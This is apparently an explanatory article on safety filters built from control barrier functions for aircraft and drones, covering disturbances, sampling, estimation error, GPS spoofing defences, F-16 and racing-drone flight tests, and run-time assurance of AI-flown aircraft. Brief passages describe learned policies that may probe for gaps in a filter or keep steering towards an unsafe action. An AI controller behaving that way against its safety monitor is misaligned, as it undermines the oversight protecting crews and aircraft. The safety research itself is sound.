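With γ = 0.1 per second, the right side equals −0.1(h + 100). If z = h + 100, then z and h change at the same rate, so the inequality becomes dz/dt ≥ −γz. This is the original barrier condition for a fence 100 m further out. The proof from the first section then shows that z never becomes negative, so h never falls below −100 m.

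The aircraft can therefore cross the fence, but by no more than 100 m, where the filter commands a 10 m/s retreat that cancels the wind. If the nominal controller keeps steering toward the fence, the aircraft crosses it about 30 seconds after the filter first acts and is 95 m past it 30 seconds later. A five-second gust that hits the aircraft at the fence pushes it at most 39 m beyond.

This weaker guarantee is called input-to-state safety. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defined it as forward invariance of an enlarged safe set, whose size depends on the largest possible disturbance. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also requires the enlarged set to grow steadily with the disturbance and to equal the original set when the disturbance is zero.

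A higher gain reduces the crossing, to 50 m at γ = 0.2, but the filter then waits until 1,000 m before it acts. The alternative is to add a robustness term to the condition, as Molnar and colleagues do in their velocity filter. With a term of 3 m/s, the filter enforces a commanded closing speed of at most γh − 3. The wind then leaves a shortfall of 7 m/s instead of 10, and the largest crossing falls to 70 m. The same term holds the aircraft 30 m short of the fence when there is no wind:

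| Robustness term | Held short of the fence in still air | Largest crossing, 10 m/s wind | Largest crossing, 15 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 100 m | 150 m |
| 3 m/s | 30 m | 70 m | 120 m |
| 10 m/s | 100 m | 0 m | 50 m |

Each metre per second in the term removes 10 m of usable airspace in calm weather and prevents 10 m of crossing in a strong wind. For barriers of other shapes, the usual term is σ‖∇h·g‖², which is larger where the inputs, and any disturbance acting through them, have a stronger effect on h. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) completes the square to show that a disturbance of size D can cause a crossing of at most D²/(4σγ), which is 83 m in the example. The exact figure is smaller, at 70 m, because the bound covers gradients of any length, while the gradient for a flat fence always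 has length one.

The bounds are worse for a filter that commands acceleration. The extended barrier keeps d²h/dt² + 2γ dh/dt + γ²h at or above zero. If the aircraft has an unmodelled acceleration a towards the fence, applying the argument above twice limits the crossing to a/γ². With γ = 0.1, a sustained error of 1 m/s² can carry the aircraft up to 100 m past the fence. If an intruder turns at 45 degrees of bank while the filter expects it to fly straight, the bound is 980 m, which is too large to rule out a collision when the collision radius is 30 m. A steady wind causes no such error if the aircraft measures its velocity over the ground, because that measurement already includes the wind.

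### How well the autopilot must track

Molnar and colleagues prove how quickly the autopilot must remove its error in following the safe velocity v_s. Let V be a measure of the error that is always at least half the squared difference between v_s and the actual velocity. Assume that the autopilot makes V decay at a rate of at least λ, so that dV/dt ≤ −λV. If λ is greater than the barrier gain γ, then the quantity

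h_V = h − V/(2σ(λ − γ))

stays non-negative once it starts non-negative. Since V cannot be negative, h is at least as large as h_V, and the aircraft stays inside the fence.

The subtracted term sets aside some distance for the autopilot to use up while it corrects its error. In the proof, the error can lower dh/dt by at most ‖∇h‖√(2V). The robustness term contributes σ‖∇h‖² in the other direction, and the decay of V contributes V/(2σ). The sum is a perfect square:

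σ‖∇h‖² − ‖∇h‖√(2V) + V/(2σ) = (√σ ‖∇h‖ − √(V/(2σ)))².

A square is never negative, so h_V satisfies the barrier condition. Requiring λ > γ ensures that the error decays faster than the filter lets the distance shrink.

The simulations use γ = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and σ = 3. If the velocity is initially wrong by 10 m/s, h must start at 83 m or more. An error of 20 m/s raises this to 333 m. With a slower autopilot (λ = 0.11), even the 10 m/s error requires 833 m. Doubling σ halves all these distances but limits the commanded velocity as if the fence were 60 m closer instead of 30 m.

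The theorem requires the tracking error to decay to zero. If the autopilot never fully corrects for a steady wind, this assumption fails and the aircraft can again cross the boundary by a bounded amount. Behaviour missing from the model can have the same effect. For example, the lag model of Singletary and colleagues excludes the possibility that the load factor overshoots its command in flight. An engineer therefore still needs the equations of flight to show that the autopilot tracks well enough.

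### Estimating the error instead of assuming the worst

A designer who protects against a 10 m/s wind with a fixed term gives up 100 m of airspace even on calm days. A disturbance observer can recover most of that airspace. It calculates the difference between the motion the model predicts and the motion the sensors measure, and attributes that difference to a disturbance.

*Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) adds the disturbance estimate and a bound on its error to the barrier condition. The error from the initial guess fades, but some error remains because the estimate lags behind a changing disturbance. In the running example, suppose the wind never changes faster than 0.5 m/s² and the observer corrects its error at a rate of 1 per second. An initial error of 10 m/s then falls to about 1 m/s in three seconds and settles at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the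 margin at the fence shrinks from 100 m to 5 m.

The designer now needs a bound on how quickly the wind changes and a bound on the starting error, instead of a bound on the wind's strength. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) assumes limits on both the size and the rate of change of the model error. Its observer makes the safety filter of a small fixed-wing aircraft less cautious when the model's aerodynamic coefficients are wrong, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning separately compensates for the same errors. The paper also assumes that the control surfaces can directly counteract every such error. This is reasonable for an aircraft's rotation but not for wind, which changes the aircraft's path over the ground without acting through the controls.

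Wind also affects airspeed, on which lift depends. Arenas-Uribe and colleagues therefore include a wind estimate and a bound on its error in the barriers that keep their simulated aircraft's airspeed between 2 and 20 m/s. If the estimate could be wrong by up to 1 m/s, for instance, the controller would have to keep the estimated airspeed between 3 and 19 m/s.

An observer and a barrier can also help independently. *Reference-Model-Guided Distributed MPC for UAV Swarm Formation Flying Under Switching Directed Graphs* (2026) tested them separately on a simulated drone swarm in wind. The swarm held its intended direction better with the observer. With the observer switched off, the barrier increased the minimum safety distance in 20 trials, while path lengths and control effort stayed about the same. The tests did not measure how much an observer could reduce the barrier's margin.

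Adaptive methods suit errors that stay constant, such as a wrong mass or drag coefficient. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, from July 2026, starts with a known range for each uncertain parameter. During flight, an estimator narrows the range and supplies a guaranteed bound on the remaining error. The computer simulates the backup manoeuvre with the current estimates and requires the path to clear every constraint by enough to cover that error. This extra clearance shrinks as data arrive. If the data contain little information about a parameter, the clearance needed to cover its error stays large, but the safety proof still holds.

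The method was tested in simulation on a quadrotor about 59 percent heavier than modeled, with five other parameters also uncertain. The quadrotor had to approach a wall without dropping below a minimum height. An ordinary backup barrier overestimated how well the vehicle could climb, so it intervened too late and the quadrotor sank below the minimum. The adaptive version kept it above the minimum and within its control limits.

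The extra clearance shrinks the implicit safe set. The original set is control invariant, but the smaller one may not be, so the optimiser may find no permitted command. The smaller set may even be empty at the start of the flight. If the optimiser fails during the flight, the computer can switch to the backup controller, which must be safe for every parameter value in the original range.

For the turning aircraft, wind makes such a backup controller harder to design. At 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, a full circle takes 128 seconds, so in a 10 m/s wind an aircraft that holds the bank drifts 1,280 m downwind per circle. The safe circles that served as a backup set in still air move towards the fence, so the controller must steer relative to the ground to keep them in place.

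### If the assumed bound is wrong

All of these methods depend on a bound that the designer has to choose. With the simple robustness term, underestimating the wind has limited consequences: if the designer allows for 10 m/s and the wind reaches 15 m/s, the aircraft crosses the boundary by up to 50 m. If an observer is designed for wind changes of 0.5 m/s² and the wind changes at 2 m/s², the observer has a lasting error of up to 2 m/s, which permits a crossing of up to 15 m.

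These crossings stay limited as long as the aircraft can still carry out the filter's commands. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) says only that safety may no longer be guaranteed once the disturbance exceeds its bound. With a backup manoeuvre, the loss of safety can be abrupt. If the filter waits until the last safe moment to begin a turn at 45 degrees of bank, and the aircraft reaches only 40, the turn radius grows from about 4,080 m to 4,860 m and the aircraft crosses the fence by about 780 m. The filter cannot correct this because it has already commanded the full manoeuvre and no stronger command is available.

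A wider bound protects against this mistake but shrinks the implicit safe set. An adaptive method still requires the designer to specify a range for the mass, and if the true mass lies outside that range, the estimator's error bound is no longer guaranteed.

### What happens between two updates

The central theorem does not account for a flight computer holding each command until the next update. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that meeting the barrier condition only when each command is calculated is not enough to ensure safety.

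For example, suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s exactly along the edge of a circular geofence with a radius of 5 km. At that instant h is zero and is not changing, so the condition holds. The computer then keeps the aircraft on a straight course until the next update, which takes it out of the circle. It ends up 4 m outside with one update per second, and 4 cm outside with ten.

High gains make the problem worse. With γ at 20 per second and ten updates per second, an aircraft 10 m from a flat fence and closing at 200 m/s would be 10 m past it by the next update. With the velocity filter and a flat fence, the distance after each update period T is at least (1 − γT) times the distance before, so the aircraft never crosses if T is at most 1/γ. For γ = 0.1 per second, that limit is ten seconds.

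One remedy is to add a margin to the condition. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) makes the margin proportional to the sampling period and proves that this keeps the system safe at all times, including between updates. The margin covers the most that h could change in one period, which is 10 m for an aircraft flying at 200 m/s with 20 updates per second. A larger margin generally requires larger corrections, so designers look for the smallest sufficient one.

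*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows a small excursion from the safe set. It proves that, for any excursion size the designer tolerates, a system that starts in a slightly enlarged safe set stays there if the error from holding each command between updates is small enough. Fast updates keep this error small, but the required rate can be high. Squires and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simulation had to run at 200 updates per second to avoid collisions. They add that such short time steps make it harder to train a controller with reinforcement learning.

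The other approach is to use a condition written for discrete time from the start. If x_k is the state at update k, the filter requires

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − c) h(x_k),

where c is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. After k updates, h is at least (1 − c)^k times its starting value, so it stays non-negative at every update if it starts that way. The path between updates still needs a margin or a separate check.

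The discrete condition also makes the optimisation harder. It evaluates h at the next state, which depends on the command, so the boundary of the permitted commands may no longer be flat. Suppose a drone is flying towards a round obstacle, can set its velocity directly, and must be outside the obstacle at the next step. It can pass on the left or on the right, but the average of those two commands takes it straight into the obstacle. The set of permitted commands is therefore non-convex, even though the drone's motion is a linear function of its command. In general, an optimiser cannot find the best command from such a set in real time.

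Squires and colleagues build their barrier from an evasive manoeuvre that is always one of the permitted commands, so the aircraft has a safe choice even when the computer cannot find the permitted command closest to the nominal one. Finding that closest command is not difficult when the fence is flat and the model is linear, because the barrier function h at the next update is then linear in the command.

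Backup barriers can include the update period in the simulation. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020), the computer simulates the backup controller with each command held until the next update. The resulting implicit safe set is control invariant for a controller with the same period. However, the computer usually checks only selected points along the simulated path. If those points are one second apart, an aircraft at 200 m/s covers 200 m between them and could cut the corner of a fence without the check detecting it. The designer needs closer points or a margin that covers the gaps.

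Delay has a similar effect. At 200 m/s, a command that takes half a second to reach the controls is based on a distance that is 100 m too large, so the filter permits a closing speed 10 m/s too high. In the running example, the error shrinks as the aircraft slows, so a half-second delay does not take it across the fence. The delay matters more when the aircraft has to turn, because it comes up to 100 m closer before it begins to roll. The filter can compensate by predicting where the aircraft will be when the command takes effect and checking that state, but the prediction relies on the model. Molnar and colleagues' seven-state filter does not account for delays, though in one simulated encounter it kept a detailed F-16 model with delays clear of another aircraft.

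### Allowing for uncertain position

If the navigation system overstates the distance to a flat fence by up to 20 m, the velocity filter can let the aircraft cross the fence, but by no more than 20 m. Widening the margin by 20 m restores the guarantee that the aircraft stays inside the fence.

Errors in velocity have a larger effect. For the extended barrier with both gains at 0.1, an error of 1 m/s in the closing speed can let the aircraft cross the fence by 2/γ, or 20 m. For an aircraft flying parallel to the fence at 200 m/s, a one-degree error in the direction of travel produces an error of 3.5 m/s in the closing speed, which allows a crossing of 70 m.

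For other barriers, the designer can require the command to be safe for every state consistent with the measurements. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses a state estimate and a bound on its error to strengthen the barrier condition without constructing a new h. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) addresses the same problem, in which the controller has only the estimate but the condition must hold for the true state.

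The controls may not be able to satisfy the stronger condition. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined an allowance for measurement error with backup sets and tested the method on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. Researchers later pointed out that allowing for error in the current state is not enough, because the error also affects the predicted path.

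van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, include this effect. Their computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and surrounds the path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. It counts the estimate as safe if the whole tube obeys the constraints and ends inside the backup set. The backup controller also acts on the estimate, so its commands are slightly wrong for the true state. The proof treats this as an extra disturbance that the controller must withstand inside the backup set. Under these assumptions, some command within the control limits always keeps the true aircraft safe.

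As with the adaptive barriers, the tightened set may not be control invariant, so the optimiser may find no permitted command. The backup controller then takes over, though this did not happen in the simulations. New measurements can also shift the estimate suddenly and make the commands chatter near the edge of the set. An extra margin for these shifts reduced the chattering.

The width of the tube determines whether the method is practical. The general formula multiplies the initial error by a factor that grows exponentially with the simulated time. With a growth rate of 0.1 per second, an error of 20 m grows to 490 m in the 32 seconds the aircraft needs to turn parallel to the fence. A bound that uses the structure of the model can be much tighter. If position error grows only because the velocity is wrong by up to 1 m/s, the same 20 m grows to 52 m.

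van Wijk and colleagues leave model error out of this work on purpose. Their earlier methods for model error assume that the computer knows the true state, and so do the adaptive backup barriers of July 2026. An aircraft has both kinds of error at once, and the proof for one does not automatically cover the other.

### When the position is false

An error bound applies only to a sensor that is working normally. A corrupted or falsified satellite signal can be wrong by any amount. If the navigation system reports 2,500 m to the fence when the true distance is 2,000 m, the filter correctly calculates from the wrong distance and protects a line 500 m beyond the fence, and nothing in the barrier condition reveals the error.

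Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, designed a defence that does not depend on any single sensor being correct. The designer sets the maximum number of measurements that could be false at once. The computer then leaves out each possible group of that size in turn and checks whether a single vehicle path could fit all the remaining measurements, given the recent commands and normal sensor noise. If so, the current state on that path is plausible. The filter searches for the command closest to the nominal one that is safe for every plausible state, with a margin for noise.

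The researchers tested the secure filter on a quadrotor that had to stay inside a square, 12 m wide in simulation and 6 m wide in flight. The filter used eight measurements, two for each component of horizontal position and velocity, and the researchers falsified one position measurement. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square when that measurement was frozen at one value or scaled down, but not when noise was added. A constant shift of 0.5 m was harmless in simulation, but a shift of 1.5 m took the real drone outside. In every case where the drone left the square with the ordinary filter, the secure filter brought it back and it resumed its route.

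The real drone flew more cautiously than necessary on one side of the square when its position measurement was shifted. This is probably because a constant shift is consistent with the measured velocity, so the computer had no way to distinguish the true position from the false one and had to allow for both. A frozen position, by contrast, does not match the measured velocity of a moving drone.

The tests were milder than real interference because both sets of in-flight measurements came from the same navigation unit, and the researchers altered one copy in software. The guarantee also assumes that no more measurements are false than the designer allowed for, and that the rest are enough to determine the state. The computer checks eight combinations to allow for one false measurement out of eight, but it would have to check 15,504 to allow for five out of 20.

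The theorem also assumes that a command safe for every plausible state exists, which Tan and colleagues describe as hard to verify. If one plausible position is beyond the left fence and another is beyond the right, the filter would have to move the aircraft left and right at once. In such cases the drone received a command to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft would need a backup manoeuvre that is safe from all the plausible positions, and there may not be one.

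*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) keeps one estimate for each pattern of faults, leaving out the affected sensors, and looks for a command that is safe for all the estimates. It has the same difficulty, because false measurements can make the estimates differ so much that no such command exists, and the method then has to rule out some of them. For vehicles with a laser scanner, *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (2022) excludes sensors whose readings conflict. For linear systems, *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions for computing in advance a safe set that holds however a limited number of sensors are falsified.

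During ordinary motion, a steered vehicle can lose the sensor redundancy it needs to withstand spoofing. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) simulated a vehicle with five sensors, two of them false. Without the defence, the path reported to its remote controller looked normal while the vehicle left its permitted band. With the defence, the filter kept the vehicle inside the band and intervened only near the edge. Any three sensors were enough to determine the vehicle's state, except when it stood still or kept moving exactly along one of the map's axes. An aircraft with similar sensors would meet this exception on a long straight leg due north.

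Duplicate sensors help only if they fail separately. Two satellite receivers can both be wrong if the signals they share are false. The aircraft therefore needs another source, such as an inertial unit, which works out position from measured acceleration and rotation. Its error typically grows by one nautical mile per hour, so the margin must widen by about 310 m after ten minutes without a trusted position.

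Position data from other aircraft can also be wrong. Many aircraft broadcast their own position, usually from satellite navigation, through a system called ADS-B. The messages do not prove who sent them, and a receiving aircraft has no redundant readings from the sender's sensors to check them against. An error in the reported position shifts the protected zone around the sender by the same amount. A report of an aircraft that does not exist can make the filter turn the drone unnecessarily, possibly towards a boundary. The tests by Tan and colleagues concern only the drone's own position.

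An aircraft can check the broadcasts it receives against its own radar or cameras, and enlarge the collision radius when they disagree or when the broadcasts stop arriving. If the filter assumes the intruder is flying straight when it is turning at 45 degrees of bank, the predicted position is wrong by about 5 m after one second and 120 m after five. A fixed collision radius of 30 m would cover the error at one second but not at five.

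## What has been shown in flight and in realistic simulation?

A flight test exposes a filter to wind, delay, sensor noise and modelling error at once. In one set of flights, a racing drone flying at more than 100 km/h stopped before reaching a geofence. In another, a modified F-16 stayed within limits on position and height while its pilot tried to break them. Both aircraft used the blending filter, which mixes the nominal command with a backup manoeuvre, so neither test is evidence for the quadratic program or the backstepping barrier.

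### A racing drone at 104 km/h

A drone is the easier case because its backup manoeuvre can be to stop. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) fitted the filter to a quadrotor flown by a human pilot over a radio link. The backup controller brakes the drone to a hover. If the drone is close to the boundary, the controller also backs it away, because if it only stopped there, the pilot would be unable to fly it away again.

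The filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller. It simulated the backup manoeuvre and mixed the commands 400 times a second, taking about 0.35 milliseconds each time. The filter adjusted only the throttle and rotation rates that the pilot requested, and the drone's flight controller still drove the motors. The model included the short delay before the drone reaches a requested rate.

High speed required one change to the blending formula. A setting that brakes smoothly at 100 km/h is needlessly cautious when the drone is creeping along near the fence. The researchers therefore divided h_I, the safety value from the simulated manoeuvre, by the speed v towards the boundary. The weight of the backup command became

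μ = e^(−η h_I/v),

so that the filter responds roughly to the time left, not the distance left.

In the main test, the pilot flew toward a barrier 40 m from the starting point, reached 104 km/h and kept commanding the drone forward. The drone began to brake 15 m from the barrier and stopped 1.7 m short of it. It tilted almost 90 degrees to brake, and its deceleration averaged about 3.2 g. In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 m, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell until it reached 60 km/h, then recovered and stopped 1.8 m above the ground. In each of four more flights, the drone approached a barrier two to four times and never crossed one.

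Simulations run beforehand came close to these results. The simulated drone fell 10 km/h faster than the real one, which the researchers attributed to their model leaving out air resistance. The agreement suggests that a simple model is good enough for a vehicle that can stop within 15 m. A fast jet needs a kilometre or more to turn away, so its filter must predict much further ahead.

### The same filter on an F-16

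Singletary and colleagues developed Guardrails, an aircraft controller based on barrier functions. They tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California, in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, and published the results in 2026. The flights used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and be flown by experimental software. They believe Guardrails was the first controller of its kind to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

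The filter's model has eight states: two horizontal coordinates, the altitude, the roll, pitch and heading angles, the roll rate P and the load factor N. Its two inputs are a commanded roll rate u_P and a commanded load factor u_N. Position follows from speed and direction, as in the seven-state model. The other equations are

dφ/dt = P + (Ng/V) sin φ tan θ

dθ/dt = (g/V)(N cos φ − cos θ)

dψ/dt = Ng sin φ / (V cos θ)

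dP/dt = (u_P − P)/τ_P

dN/dt = (u_N − N)/τ_N

The seven-state model assumed that the wing always supplies the lift a turn needs. In this model, lift is a state that approaches the commanded value with a lag set by the time constant τ_N. If the aircraft banks without pulling harder, N cos φ falls below cos θ and the nose drops. The equations include the speed V but don't describe how it changes, because Guardrails does not control the throttle. The model also leaves out wind and assumes that the nose points exactly along the flight path.

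The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. Its controller rolls to a chosen bank angle, uses the load factor to hold height, and rolls out as the turn nears completion. The researchers tuned it using simulation and pilots' comments on how it felt. The same manoeuvre works for every position limit because a level turn leads away from the fence and crosses neither a floor nor a ceiling. The filter combines the limits by taking their exact minimum. That function has a kink, but this causes no problem because the filter doesn't need gradients.

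### Pilots against the limits

The tests became harder step by step, and in each the pilot deliberately flew at the limits:

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stopped at 4 g, and the measured load went slightly over |
| Floor at 18,700 ft, ceiling at 22,700 ft | Climbed into the ceiling, then pushed down into the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bounced mildly |
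| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then tried to roll into it | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence and floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Attacked the fence repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | The aircraft kept to the fence and the floor, and the load again went slightly over |

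In the geofence test, a real F-16 flew the running example, starting at right angles to the fence. On that approach the backstepping barrier could only brake, but the F-16 turned because its backup manoeuvre always turns left or right. The pilot's and the filter's commands began to differ markedly about 25 seconds into the test. Between about 35 and 60 seconds, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the fence, and the filter reduced those commands to almost nothing.

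One aim of the altitude test was for the pilot to always keep partial control, and the backup's weight μ did stay below 1 throughout. But at the fence, μ was close to 1 for as long as the pilot pushed against it, so the pilot had almost no control. The pilot regained control quickly after they stopped pushing, and μ soon fell to zero when they lowered the nose to leave the ceiling.

The combined tests are the most informative because the aircraft must use the same lift to stay within each limit. A level turn at 60 degrees of bank needs 2 g, and the filter commanded between 1 and 3 g while it turned the aircraft away from the fence and stopped its descent. In a later test it banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, where a level turn needs 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. Even at 4 g, the aircraft would accelerate upward at only about 0.35 m/s², so if it were sinking at 20 m/s, it would take almost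 a minute to level off unless it reduced its bank.

That conflict did not become critical in flight. When the aircraft reached the floor during the second run at the fence, the pilot was also pulling up, so the filter only had to cap the pull at 4 g. The encounter therefore tested the load limit well but the floor only weakly.

### Overshoots, bouncing and lost speed

Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 test points succeeded, but the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g in several tests, which they call minor safety violations. The filter capped only the command. That is enough in the model but not on the real aircraft, because its controls respond in a more complicated way. The researchers propose adding a margin to the capped command, or using a better actuator model and treating the load factor as a state that the filter must protect.

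The bouncing appeared while the pilot was pushing against an altitude limit. The same back-and-forth between the two commands made van Wijk and colleagues' simulated aircraft roll repeatedly beside a fence. Cutting the pilot's authority more sharply near the limit or using a stronger backup manoeuvre would have damped the bouncing. Singletary and colleagues did neither because they gave high priority to leaving the pilot adequate control there. A pilot can also stop pushing against the limit, which a learned policy may not do.

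The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor, partly because of the shape of the blending curve. If an exponential curve gives the backup command half the weight at 100 m above the floor in level flight, the command still has an eighth of the weight at 300 m and 3 percent at 500 m. With a steeper curve, the filter would start to act closer to the floor but take over more abruptly. The researchers suggest tuning the curve or improving the backup manoeuvre, but note that tuning the curve to reduce the bouncing would also reduce the pilot's authority.

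Some tests brought rapid losses of speed. The proposed remedy is to add limits on the pitch angle and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. This problem may matter more than the others, because the filter's prediction depends on a speed that it does not control. If a wing can supply at most 4 g at 200 m/s, it can supply only 2.25 g at 150 m/s, because its maximum lift falls with the square of the speed. A filter that still assumed 4 g at the lower speed would predict a level turn with a radius of about 590 m, but the aircraft's tightest possible level turn would have a radius of about 1,140 m. Nothing in the published results suggests that the F-16 came close to this, but the eight-state model could not have ruled it out.

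### Which premises held

The F-16 tests clearly met the first of the central theorem's five premises, a safe start. The level turn supplies the second, a valid barrier, but with two gaps. The formula given as an example of the backup set checks only the heading, so it would also admit an aircraft that had turned around but was below the floor. Choosing the shorter side also makes the backup command jump when the aircraft is exactly head-on, which was its course at the start of the geofence test. Neither gap caused trouble in flight.

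The remaining premises held only approximately. The model was deliberately simplified, and the filter treated the navigation system's estimates as exact. Software converted the pilot's pitch-rate request into a load factor, the filter adjusted it, and a Lockheed Martin module converted the result back into a pitch rate for the aircraft's own control system. Because the filter's commands reached the control surfaces indirectly, the measured load factor lagged slightly behind the commanded one.

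Singletary and colleagues answer that existing theory extends guarantees from simplified models to full ones, and that such filters have worked on drones and legged robots. Molnar and colleagues' theorem for the velocity filter is one example, and it gives a margin in metres once the tracking error is known. The F-16 paper does not calculate this margin. Its flights show that the errors were small enough in these manoeuvres, but do not establish a limit on how large the errors could become.

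### A neural network at the controls, in simulation

A human flew every test in the Guardrails paper, although its introduction discusses supervising both human pilots and AI controllers. The aircraft also did not have to avoid any other traffic. Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance, which would use an evasive manoeuvre as the backup, to future work.

A simulation by Molnar and colleagues addresses both gaps to a small degree. Its model of the X-62A is far more detailed than the one the filter uses. Engineers built it by identifying separate linear models, including time delays, from flight-test data for different flight conditions and stitching them together. The nominal controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given height, heading and speed. It commanded the throttle lever, the roll rate and the load factor.

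In the test, the network flew the aircraft towards another. Software translated the network's commands into the accelerations and rotation rates of the seven-state model, the backstepping barrier corrected them, and the software translated them back. The aircraft manoeuvred out of the way and kept its distance, even though the filter did not model the delays or the aerodynamics.

The simulator also monitored many other limits, including angle of attack, sideslip, speed, load factor and the movement of the control surfaces, and would have stopped the run if the aircraft had exceeded any of them. The aircraft stayed within them all, but only because Molnar and colleagues tuned the filter until the run passed. No theorem guarantees that the aircraft will stay within those limits, so a filter tuned on one encounter may let it exceed them in another.

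The result is evidence that a barrier built on seven states can work on a much more complicated aircraft. It is weaker evidence about learned policies, because the network only had to hold level flight and endangered the aircraft only by staying on course. It did not manoeuvre aggressively or search for gaps in the filter. The simulation also had no geofence, and Molnar and colleagues describe it as a first step towards validation.

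### How the Air Force kept AI-flown aircraft safe

AI agents had already flown the real X-62A. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 under Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In September 2023, the AI-flown aircraft had its first dogfight with a crewed F-16. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Engineers retrained the agents daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the test campaign.

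The published safeguards were pilots, procedures and a simpler kind of supervisor. According to Edwards Air Force Base, two pilots stayed in the cockpit and the team flew defensive manoeuvres first. The X-62A also has safety trips, which switch off the experimental controller when the aircraft leaves a permitted range. This range is narrower than the F-16's full flight capability, so the safety pilot has room to recover. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits this design for the pace of the work, because the team could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness problems.

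A safety trip ends the test, whereas a barrier function is meant to let the flight continue. The two can work together. In the Guardrails flights, for example, one purpose of the load limit was to avoid setting off a trip.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A filter based on barrier functions would enforce separation and a geofence, with safety trips to back it up. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time, and would do so if other traffic came near. The leader could at first be simulated on the ground, so that a mistake would not put two real aircraft at risk. Flights would take place only in daylight and clear weather.

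The analysis covers the ways each command could cause harm: being given at the wrong moment, withheld when needed, sent too early or too late, or held for too long or too short a time. A filter can fail in all of these ways. For example, the F-16's early response to the altitude floor was harmless in an empty test range, but an unexpected early turn could endanger an aircraft flying in formation.

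Later flights have moved closer to the missing experiment. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran two programmes on the X-62A at the same time. In one, HAVE HEAT, AI agents used an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The other, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put a third party's autonomous agent on the aircraft and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by the operator. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, gives no details of how the rules work or how often they intervened, so it is unclear whether they use barrier functions.

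### From a test range to certification

The Air Force flies the X-62A as a test aircraft with a safety pilot, which requires much less evidence than carrying passengers. Fourteen successes are few by civil standards. Even if they had been independent trials of the same task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing by testing alone that failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that an autonomous controller might need hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

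Run-time assurance offers a way round this, because the evidence can focus on the supervisor. The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, the industry standard for the approach, describes how monitors and recovery functions developed to a known level of assurance can bound the behaviour of a complex function that was not. The basic arrangement switches control from the complex function to a recovery function, as in Auto GCAS. A filter that mixes the two functions' commands fits this pattern less well, since part of the unassured command still reaches the controls. The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer can rely on it for certification only if the regulator accepts it.

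Regulators have also looked at assuring the neural network itself. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes a joint project of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the company Daedalean that flight-tested a neural network that guides light aircraft to a runway by camera. The network detected runways from up to 5 km away, and the project examined whether it could serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails. The project also found Daedalean's development process, called learning assurance, compatible with the FAA's regulatory framework. The network recognises runways but does not fly the aircraft, so the project does not show how a regulator would assess a learned policy that issues flight commands. A camera-based position source like this could still help a barrier filter when the satellite signal has failed or been falsified.

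## How is a reinforcement-learning controller trained and flown with the filter?

The central theorem covers every nominal controller, so an engineer could train a policy without a filter and add one before flight. The aircraft would stay inside the fence, but it might fly badly because the policy was not trained with a filter changing its commands. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier reports that a policy unaware of the filter may repeatedly attempt the same unsafe action. At a geofence, such a policy would keep steering outwards while the filter kept turning the aircraft back.

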